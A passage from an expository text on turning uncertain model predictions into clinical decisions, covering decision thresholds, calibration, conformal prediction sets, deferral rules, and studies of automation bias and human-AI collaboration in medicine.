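Marcoci and colleagues propose running peer review as a structured elicitation, using the IDEA protocol. Three to seven reviewers would answer fixed questions about a paper's quality, and the editor would receive their combined scores and their reasons. For the surgical unit, one question might be how likely it is that the surgeon's list omits a unit with a complication rate above 20%. A reviewer who answers 70% when the others answer 10% may know about the closed units.

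IDEA does not require consensus, whereas the chair of a SSHAC review panel has to bring its members to a consensus view. Groups using IDEA have accurately predicted which research findings would replicate. Marcoci and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop the protocol, acknowledge that nobody has established whether it would improve peer review. Numerical scores could also make reviewers' judgments look more precise than they are.

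### A checklist for reviewers

The questions below adapt the NRC's review criteria to models that contain expert knowledge, and add points from the Swiss dispute and the earlier work on priors.

| Question for the reviewer | What to look for in the surgical unit |
|---|---|
| Is any relevant evidence missing? | A full list of comparable units, including those that closed, with reasons for each exclusion |
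| Did the team hear every serious view? | A record of the anaesthetist's estimate and of the reasons for using or rejecting it |
| Did all the experts judge the same quantity? | One written definition of a serious complication |
| Could any evidence count twice? | Proof that the surgeon, or a language model that supplied a prior, had not seen the 20 results |
| What justifies each weight? | Reasons for counting the surgeon's experience as 28 patients |
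| What justifies the rest of the model? | Reasons for assuming that all patients face the same risk |
| Is the range of uncertainty honest? | Room for every defensible rate, and no token weight on an indefensible one |
| Which judgements could change the decision? | Results with each prior and each major assumption replaced in turn, not just a comparison of final totals |
| Where does the model not apply? | A warning if the data include no patients over 80 |
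| Can an outsider reproduce the result? | The data, code, expert answers and dates of all changes |
| How independent are the reviewers? | Who chose them, what interests they have and whether they helped to build the model |
| What happened to their objections? | A written reply to each comment, and a record of any dissent |
| When does the approval expire? | A date, or an event such as a new surgical technique or a retrained model |

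## From an uncertain prediction to a decision rule

A review panel has approved the surgical unit's model, but the medical director still has to act on its predictions. A patient has just come out of surgery, and the director must decide whether to keep them in intensive care overnight. The decision depends on the probability of a serious complication and on how bad each possible mistake would be.

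### The decision threshold

A *false alarm* is a night in intensive care for a patient who would have been fine on an ordinary ward. A *miss* is a serious complication in a patient whom the director sent to the ward. Let p be the probability of a complication, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each compared with the right choice for that patient. Intensive care then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and the ward has an expected cost of p × M. Intensive care is the cheaper choice when

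(1 − p) × F < p × M, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

The fraction on the right is the *decision threshold*. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. This happens to equal the hospital's limit for pausing a unit, but that is a separate decision with its own costs. With one false alarm as the unit of cost, the two priors lead to opposite choices:

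| Prior | Probability of a complication | Expected cost of intensive care | Expected cost of the ward | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's | 14.6% | 0.85 | 0.58 | Ward |
| Flat | 22.7% | 0.77 | 0.91 | Intensive care |

M should include only the harm that intensive care would prevent. If a night there would prevent only half the harm assumed above, a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises to 33%, and the decision is the ward under either prior.

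The calculation uses only the posterior mean. With the surgeon's prior, the 90% interval for the unit's complication rate runs from about 7% to 24%. This interval includes the threshold, but that is no reason to choose intensive care. Its width matters when the director could learn more before deciding. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats gathering information as a further action with its own drawbacks. For example, observing the patient for two more hours in the recovery room might reveal enough to justify the delay.

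### When the choice of prior settles the answer

The two priors lead to different decisions for this patient only if a miss is between 3.4 and 5.9 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range the patient goes to the ward under either prior, and above it to intensive care. The director should therefore first check how firmly the hospital holds to its ratio of four.

If the ratio stays the same, the director should ask why the priors disagree. The unit's observed complication rate is exactly at the threshold, so the data alone favour neither choice, and the flat prior's pull towards 50% is a poor reason to fill a bed. The anaesthetist's estimate of 22.7% is based on experience and deserves more attention, but all three pools of the two experts' priors give estimates below 20%, so the ward still has a slightly lower expected loss.

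Comparing the possible losses also shows that a director who trusts the two figures equally should choose the ward. Choosing the ward adds a loss of 0.14 false alarms per patient if 22.7% is the right figure, while choosing intensive care adds a loss of 0.27 if 14.6% is right.

More data might not end the disagreement, but would make it less important. With 2,000 patients and the same observed rate, one estimate would be just above 20% and the other just below, and the two choices would have almost the same expected loss.

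The director should therefore follow the prior that the hospital chose in advance and record that another prior would have reversed the decision. The director should also look for facts about this patient that the model leaves out, such as frailty.

### Who should set the costs

The surgeon's experience is evidence of how often complications occur, but it does not give the surgeon special authority to decide how many unnecessary nights in intensive care are worth one avoided complication. Missed complications harm the patients who have them, while false alarms also affect other patients who need the bed. The hospital should therefore agree on this ratio with patients and staff and apply it consistently, while allowing for an individual patient's wishes.

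Professionals and the public may well disagree about the ratio. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), a study of how to display forecasts for decisions about precautionary power cuts, cites an earlier experiment with experienced grid operators and non-experts. The displays affected both groups similarly, but the operators tolerated much less risk.

The consequences of errors should also not affect the probability estimate. An expert who raises a risk estimate because a miss would be terrible counts that harm twice, once in the estimate and once in the threshold. If the estimate and the threshold are separate, the hospital can raise the threshold when beds are scarce without changing the model.

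### Calibration

A 20% threshold works as intended only if about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have a complication. A model is *calibrated* if its predictions match the observed frequencies in this way at every level of risk. To measure calibration, an analyst groups similar predictions and compares each group's average prediction with its observed rate. The *expected calibration error* is the weighted average of the gaps:

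ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |observed rate − average prediction|

n_g is the number of cases in a group and N is the total. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a severely miscalibrated AI system that selected puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions. The probabilities it assigned to its own actions averaged 97%, but only 53% of the placements were right, and the calibration error was 0.44. When the researchers separately asked for a probability for each candidate piece, the error fell to 0.15.

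A small average error can still cause many wrong decisions. Suppose the hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Observed complication rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 5% |
| 15% | 300 | 25% |
| 40% | 100 | 40% |

The calibration error is only 0.03, but all 300 patients in the middle group would go to the ward when they should stay in intensive care. The extra loss equals that of 75 false alarms. If the model had predicted 35% for these patients, the calibration error would be the same and no decision would be wrong. Hullman and colleagues note that calibration error puts a loose upper limit on the loss from trusting the predictions. The hospital should therefore check calibration near its own threshold.

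A well-calibrated model may still fail to distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. If 20% of patients have complications, a model that predicts a 20% risk for everyone is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding who should stay.

Calibration can also fail when the population changes. Suppose a model is calibrated for patients with a 20% complication rate, and the hospital starts treating a healthier group with a rate of 10%. If the recorded features are distributed as before both among patients with complications and among those without, the odds of a complication fall to 4/9 of their old value for every patient. A predicted risk of 22.7% should then be 11.6%, but a decision based on the uncorrected risk would still be to use intensive care. Small samples seldom reveal such errors. Among 20 patients with a true risk of 20%, anywhere from one to seven complications would be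 unsurprising.

### How conformal prediction builds a set

Calibration is harder when there are many possible answers. Suppose a patient develops a fever after surgery and a neural network estimates the probability of each possible cause. Hullman and colleagues explain that such probabilities are often unreliable and that the data needed to calibrate them grow exponentially with the number of answers. Conformal prediction, which Hobor and colleagues used to correct language models' intervals, can avoid this problem by producing a *prediction set*, a list of possible answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. The steps for a 90% rate are as follows.

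1. The hospital sets aside 99 past cases that the model did not train on and whose causes are known.
2. For each case, an analyst calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true cause.
3. The analyst sorts the scores and takes the 90th lowest as the cut-off. With n cases and an allowed error rate of α, this is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, the set contains every cause whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

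Suppose the cut-off is 0.88, so the set includes every cause with a probability of at least 12%. If the model gives wound infection 55%, pneumonia 25%, a blood clot 15% and a drug reaction 5%, the set contains the first three.

The method assumes that the old cases and the new one are exchangeable. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even for a bad model, although its prediction sets may be too large to be useful.

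The guarantee is an average over patients and over possible samples of past cases, so it does not mean that this patient's set has a 90% chance of containing the true cause. Hullman and colleagues nevertheless found applied papers that describe it as a personalised measure. The guarantee holds for samples of any size, which *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory* (2025) notes is often cited as an advantage, but the rate the hospital actually gets varies more when there are fewer past cases. Its standard deviation around 90% is about 3 percentage points with 99 cases and about 6.5 points with 19.

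An overall rate of 90% can also hide complete failure on a rare cause. If blood clots cause 5% of fevers, the sets could miss every clot and still reach 90% by including the true cause in about 95% of the other fevers. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon studied this problem in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025), using photographs of plants and animals, where many species have few examples. A separate cut-off for each species protects the rare ones but makes the sets extremely large. One of their solutions averages each species' cut-off with the overall one. It guarantees only 80% coverage when the target is 90%, although coverage in their tests stayed close to the target.

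A prediction set also doesn't show which of its members is most likely, because it includes every answer that passes the cut-off without ranking them. Suppose the hospital used a set for the overnight decision, again with a cut-off of 0.88. At a risk of 14.6% or 22.7%, the set would contain both "complication" and "no complication", so the director could not apply the 20% threshold. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of models for chronic kidney disease, labels such cases "ambiguous". It adds that nobody has tested how clinicians and patients in kidney care respond to this label.

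*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) analyses one way to act on a set, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome on the ward is a miss, with a loss of 4, and in intensive care it is a false alarm, with a loss of 1, so this rule would keep the patient in intensive care. A director who treated the two outcomes as equally likely would do the same, since 50% is above the threshold. But at the surgeon's estimate of 14.6%, intensive care has a higher expected loss than the ward. A calibrated probability is therefore more useful for a yes-or-no decision with known losses. A set is more useful for the patient with a fever, because it gives the doctor a short list of causes to investigate.

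### What people do with displayed uncertainty

A hospital can report uncertainty in several forms, and each supports a different use.

| Form | Example | Use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | A 14.6% risk of a complication | Comparing the risk with a threshold | It misleads if the model is miscalibrated |
| Interval | A complication rate between 7% and 24% | Judging whether more data could change a decision | Readers may confuse its width with its height |
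| Prediction set | Infection, pneumonia or a clot | Choosing which tests to run | It gives no ranking |
| Words | "A complication is unlikely" | Giving a rough impression | People attach different numbers to the same words |
| No answer | A notice that the model has withheld its prediction | Leaving the decision to a person | Readers may take the notice as a hint |

Experiments have given mixed results for prediction sets. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), 450 people classified photographs, emotions in online comments, or names in sentences. People answered more accurately with conformal sets than with lists of exactly three answers that contained the truth equally often. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with the conformal sets and 55.4% with the lists of three. But the model's top answer for emotions was right 67.2% of the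 time, and the model was also more accurate than people with conformal sets on the names. The participants did not see the model's ranking, so they did not know which answer it ranked first.

Prediction sets may help more when a model's probabilities stop being reliable. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 600 people, comparing sets with displays of the top one or ten answers and their probabilities. On ordinary images, the sets were no better than these displays and sometimes worse. On images distorted by effects such as blur or frost, the sets improved accuracy, although many were much longer.

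Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, tested advice in the form of a set of possible diagnoses on 62 cardiologists reading heart traces. Those who received a set were more accurate than those who received a single diagnosis, especially on complex cases and among doctors with less than ten years' experience. The researchers simulated the advice system, so the result supports offering a set but does not show how well a working model would perform.

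Intervals were much less successful in a study of nurse scheduling. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, showed 16 hospital staff forecasts of care demand and staff absences, with and without 95% intervals. The staff had average scores of at least 0.94 out of 1 when identifying days that needed action, but scored between 0.28 and 0.50 when asked which days had the most or least uncertain forecasts. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the shaded band instead of its widest or narrowest part, even though an explanatory note was available.

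The intervals also lowered the staff's average confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Rollwagen and colleagues found no significant link between confidence and performance, so there was no evidence that lower confidence led to better plans. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another planner would schedule spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. The study was small, and the researchers drew the intervals by hand to suit the tasks, but it suggests that planners might do better with the probability that a shift will be short-staffed, which they could compare with a threshold.

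More detailed information about uncertainty does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions. All saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, and half were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words.

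| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link to check | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, and scores for each step made them check its sources less. None of the differences in accuracy was significant. The scores could help only so much because language models are often confident when wrong, and the researchers deliberately kept this fault. The three displays also used different calculations and graphics, so differences between their effects could come from the level of detail or from the design.

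Verbal warnings also depend on accurate targeting. In the puzzle study, 210 people judged whether the AI had chosen the right piece, and only one of the five groups could see its choice. People given only the AI's usual messages accepted 78% of the wrong choices. When the researchers added precise descriptions, and expressed doubt about the wrong choices, people accepted only 36% of those but still accepted 74% of the right ones. The researchers could target the doubt this way because they knew which choices were wrong. Poelitz and colleagues found that warnings based on the AI's own uncertainty could do more harm than good, because that uncertainty barely distinguished right choices from wrong ones.

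Words that express uncertainty also need a shared meaning. For *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists placed the phrases "less likely" and "most likely" on a scale from 0 to 100 in ten example sentences each. They were warned in the instructions that their answers might change with the context.

Uncertainty scores do not guarantee caution, even among experts. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw a model's classifications of blood cells with uncertainty scores and still agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses.

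### Deferral as an algorithm

*Deferral* is a rule that sends some cases to a human and leaves others to the model. If the model decides on overnight care, its expected cost is the smaller of p × M and (1 − p) × F. Suppose a doctor misses a share m of complications, raises a false alarm for a share f of the other patients, and needs time that costs T. The doctor's expected cost is

p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F + T

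The algorithm defers to the doctor when the doctor's expected loss is lower than the model's, so it needs estimates of the doctor's accuracy as well as the patient's risk. Developers usually estimate accuracy from decisions that people made without AI, and assume that people will decide the same way after the model defers.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. They treated patients in written cases of breathing failure, which could have several causes at once. The clinicians first worked without AI. One group then saw all of a model's predictions. For the other group, the researchers withheld some predictions and showed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. They withheld the wrong predictions and, to imitate an imperfect system, a few correct ones.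 The results below cover the conditions that the withheld predictions were about.

| Situation | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra misses. The clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Misses rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test that difference properly, and the experienced group also contained more physicians.

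A change of this size can reverse a deferral decision. Suppose, for illustration, that the surgical unit's doctors make errors at these rates and that their time is free. For a patient with a 14.6% risk, the model's expected loss is 0.58. The doctor's is 0.52 at the error rates from the cases without AI, so the algorithm defers, but 0.60 at the rates measured after deferral, so the model should decide. Using the second set of rates also narrows the range of risks that justifies deferral from 13–33% to 15–26%.

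Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A working system has to choose without knowing the diagnoses, and language models often choose badly. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) gave them psychiatric cases and allowed them to abstain. Most still made a diagnosis in over 60% of the cases that experts considered to have too little information. One model that abstained more readily also abstained in nearly 60% of the cases with enough information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites similar evidence that models that diagnose accurately do not necessarily abstain at the right times. It adds that earlier studies did not distinguish between the steps that should follow abstention. The distinction matters because a model should ask for a missing test result but may need to refer a hard judgement to a specialist.

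A deferral rule can be unsafe even when the model's overall error rate is low. If the model's predictions are wrong for 5% of all patients, and all the errors fall in the half who are not deferred, the error rate in that half is 10%. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* therefore sets a limit on errors among patients for whom doctors act on the prediction, and a separate coverage target for the prediction sets of deferred patients. The hospital would also need to measure how many complications its doctors miss after reading the deferral message.

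## How experts weigh a model's prediction against their own judgement

When a model gives a doctor a prediction but leaves the decision to them, the doctor has to combine the prediction with everything else they know about the patient. A doctor who did this correctly would do at least as well on average as with either source alone, because they would ignore useless predictions and give good ones the right weight.

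Bayes' rule gives the correct combination. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, so that a 20% risk is odds of 1 to 4. If a doctor has already judged the odds of a complication from their own evidence, the model's prediction should change them as follows:

new odds = own odds × R

R = p(prediction | complication, own evidence) / p(prediction | no complication, own evidence)

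R is above one if the prediction is more typical of patients who go on to have a complication. It depends on the doctor's own evidence because the model may have used some of the same evidence. To describe how people depart from this rule, economists add two weights:

log(reported odds) = b × log(R) + d × log(own odds)

A doctor who updates correctly has b = d = 1. A doctor shows *automation neglect* if b is smaller than d, which means they give the prediction too little weight relative to their own evidence, and *automation bias* if b is larger than d, which means they give it too much.

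### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) estimated these weights for 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. In the study's four conditions, the radiologists saw an X-ray alone, with an AI system's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes.

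The AI system was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which did not use patients' histories. Most of the radiologists read each patient's X-ray only once. Another 33 read the X-rays of the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, and 35 read 50 patients' X-rays first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings show how a prediction changes a radiologist's judgement of the same patient.

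The experiment measured accuracy against the judgement of five experienced chest specialists from another hospital, because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors order it only for some patients. The specialists assessed all 324 patients from the X-ray and the history, and the researchers counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. The specialists could share the same errors, so accuracy in this study means only agreement with them. The main results held under several other definitions of accuracy, including one that kept only the clear cases.

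By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions did influence them, as the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. The clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. A formula that combined their unaided judgements with the AI's predictions would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

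The average effect was roughly zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and hurt when the probability it gave was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own, but made those who had confidently ruled out a finding less accurate.

Automation neglect alone cannot explain the harm. A radiologist who only underweights the AI's prediction moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision that changes as a result changes for the better. Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of the radiologists' behaviour. In the best-fitting model, radiologists both underweighted the AI's prediction and wrongly treated it as independent of their own reading. The AI's evidence had a weight of 0.26 in that model, and the radiologists' own had 0.88. The researchers did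 not preregister this part of the analysis, so the weights are less certain than the average effects.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so their judgements overlap. The surgical unit would face the same problem. Suppose 5% of patients have a serious complication after a certain operation, so the odds are 1 to 19. A doctor sees in the anaesthetic record that a patient's blood pressure was low for a long time. This triples the odds to 3 to 19, a risk of 13.6%.

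The model used the same record and also predicts 13.6%. If it used only the blood pressure, its prediction adds no information and the risk is still 13.6%. A doctor who treats the prediction as separate evidence multiplies by 3 again and gets odds of 9 to 19, or 32%. With a decision threshold of 20%, the patient spends an unnecessary night in intensive care.

The mistake can even reverse the direction of the update. Suppose the model predicts 8%, which is above the usual 5%. A doctor who counts this as separate evidence raises the estimated risk from 13.6% to 20.7%, which is over the threshold even though the doctor's first estimate and the model's prediction were both below it. But if the model used the same record as the doctor, the doctor should probably lower the estimate, because 8% is less than 13.6%.

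Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own, although correct updating would have lowered it. In 22.5% of assessments, correct updating would have moved the radiologist's probability in the opposite direction from updating that ignored the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction increased the average error by about four percentage points.

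Automation neglect partly protects people from this mistake. With a weight of 0.26, the second factor of 3 counts as only 1.33, and the doctor in the first example ends up at 17.4% instead of 32%. Telling doctors to trust the model more, without explaining the overlap, could therefore make their decisions worse.

### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. They calculated the best division of cases for one finding, a clouded area in the lungs, assuming a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing. The AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a missed finding costs a great deal, radiologists should handle about 51% of cases, mostly without the AI. Compared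 with radiologists working alone, that division would reduce the losses from wrong decisions and save $4.90 per patient. If radiologists updated correctly, far more cases would go to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

This conclusion depends on how people behaved during a short experiment with an old classifier. The participants had seen 50 examples of the AI's output but got no feedback on their own readings. The calculation also covers only one finding at a time, while a real X-ray may show several. Radiologists might read differently if they knew the AI had already handled the easy cases. Agarwal and colleagues add that the result may not apply to generative AI.

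How often experts reject a model's predictions can also change as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an approved tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots flagged by the tool at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the tool was right or started checking it less carefully, and the rejection rate alone cannot show which. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others rejected almost none.

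### When doctors follow wrong advice

Other trials appear to show automation bias. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could choose whether to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half the physicians the unchanged recommendations and the other half a version with errors planted in three of the six cases.

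Physicians given correct advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the whole difference came from the three cases with flawed advice, it averaged about 28 points on each.

This result may simply show the effect of wrong information rather than automation bias. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so the 14-point gap includes the help that the second group missed as well as any harm the errors did. If these physicians would have scored 75% on their own, for example, the flawed advice hardly hurt them. Even a doctor who gives a usually reliable source the right weight will be misled when it is wrong, and these physicians could not have known that half of the recommendations contained errors. To show automation bias, a trial would need a group without AI and a realistic rate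 of errors.

The sceptic's reading fits a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues less well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
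|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced readers gave the right rating less than half of the time when the suggestion was wrong. These readers need little help, so the wrong suggestions seem to have misled them rather than merely failed to help. The suggestions came from the researchers, not a working AI system, so these figures do not predict how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

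Advice that helps overall can also do harm in individual cases when it is wrong. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed an experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but could not ask questions. People with advice did worse than people without it on every question that the AI got wrong. On average, those with advice still did better than either people or the AI alone, but they achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain possible for someone who always knew whether to follow the advice.

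Doctors may overweight one kind of advice and underweight another. CheXpert gave the radiologists only probabilities, while ChatGPT gave the physicians written recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, assured language might make automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

### Remedies

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning system in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light. The rating and the light were based on the average of ratings from three language models from other companies or model families. This group scored 7.6 points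 higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result is encouraging, but the traffic light marked specific recommendations as suspect as well as reminding physicians to be careful. Other language models can probably detect planted errors more easily than a model's natural mistakes, because different models often make the same natural mistakes, as Zou and Liu found for priors. The trial also tested both parts of the warning together, so it does not show whether the accuracy figure helped.

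Changing who assesses the case first had less effect. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its assessment with the doctor's and comment on the differences. Doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85%, and those who wrote down their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors' own initial answers scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher than the others.

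Asking the doctor first should protect their judgement from anchoring, but in this trial it affected the AI's answers. The doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI's list then included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of the cases that the researchers checked, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If the AI's answer matches a diagnosis it was given, the match provides little new evidence, and a doctor who becomes more confident as a result is counting their own opinion twice. A hospital can avoid this by having the doctor and the AI each assess the case before either is given the other's answer.

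*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on delayed advice. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from FaceNet, a face-recognition model that was right 92.5% of the time. Letting participants request the advice did not improve their overall performance. They asked for it in about a quarter of trials and usually followed it, but they missed correct advice when they didn't ask.

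In another of the experiments, 86 people decided on their own and saw the prediction only if it contradicted them. They changed their minds in 44% of those cases.

| Share of all decisions | Advice shown at once | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Wrong, although the AI was right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Wrong, and the AI was wrong too | 2.1% | 2.8% |

The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. Delaying the advice made people less likely to accept the predictions they saw, whether right or wrong. Part of that resistance is unsurprising, because everyone who saw the delayed advice had just decided the opposite. The method also showed no message when a person and the AI made the same mistake. These shared mistakes account for about two-thirds of the errors in the table's last row.

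*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that explanations of a model's predictions do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The kind of explanation may matter. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), when the AI was right, radiologists were right 65% of the time if they saw the prediction with retrieved evidence, 60% if they saw the prediction alone, and 50% if they saw it with a map highlighting the parts of the image that influenced it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell substantially with every format.

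Training is the least tested of these remedies. The physicians who lost 14 points had all been trained, so training does not fully protect people, but the trial had no untrained group to show how much it helped. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on people working with AI has neglected learning. A course based on the radiology findings would let doctors practise on cases with known outcomes and teach them which evidence the model had already used.

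A hospital could also use a formula to combine the two judgements. The doctor would record a probability before seeing the model's, and software would merge them using weights learned from past cases, which can account for overlap between the two. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* notes that statistically combining independent judgements reliably outperforms either source alone. Kokje and colleagues cite a study in which combining one trained facial examiner's judgements with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy. The formula would need new weights whenever the model changed, and doctors might skew their estimates once they knew how the formula would use them.

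### Whether people and AI do better together

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when people alone were better than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. Only 171 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard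 deviations, compared with 0.23 in the earlier analysis.

That benchmark is demanding, because the better performer in a small experiment may partly have been lucky. Individual results also varied greatly. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and larger gains over people alone when the AI explained its answers. These comparisons are between studies that may differ in other ways, so they do not establish that dividing the work or explaining the answers caused the improvement. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

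Some studies do find that a person and a model together do better than either alone. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Their results differ from those of the two medical trials that shared a set of six cases. The earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), simply gave physicians access to GPT-4.

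| Study | AI | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with special instructions | 75% | 87% | 82% to 85% |
| Riedl and Weidmann | Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 39% | About 72% |
| Riedl and Weidmann | GPT-4o | 56% | 71% | About 80% |

Even Llama, which was worse than the average person, raised people's scores by about 16 points. Riedl and Weidmann also found gains on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so people were not just copying its answers. They attribute the difference between these results and those for one-way advice to the conversation. But the two datasets also differed in their tasks and AI systems, so confirming this would require an experiment that varied only the conversation.

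Everett and colleagues credit their gain over the earlier medical trial to the special instructions. But 32% of the doctors in that trial had never used generative AI before, compared with 8% in theirs, so greater familiarity with AI may explain part of the gain.

A meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026), found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), however, radiologists and an AI each became more accurate with the other's support.

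### Whether stronger models change the conclusion

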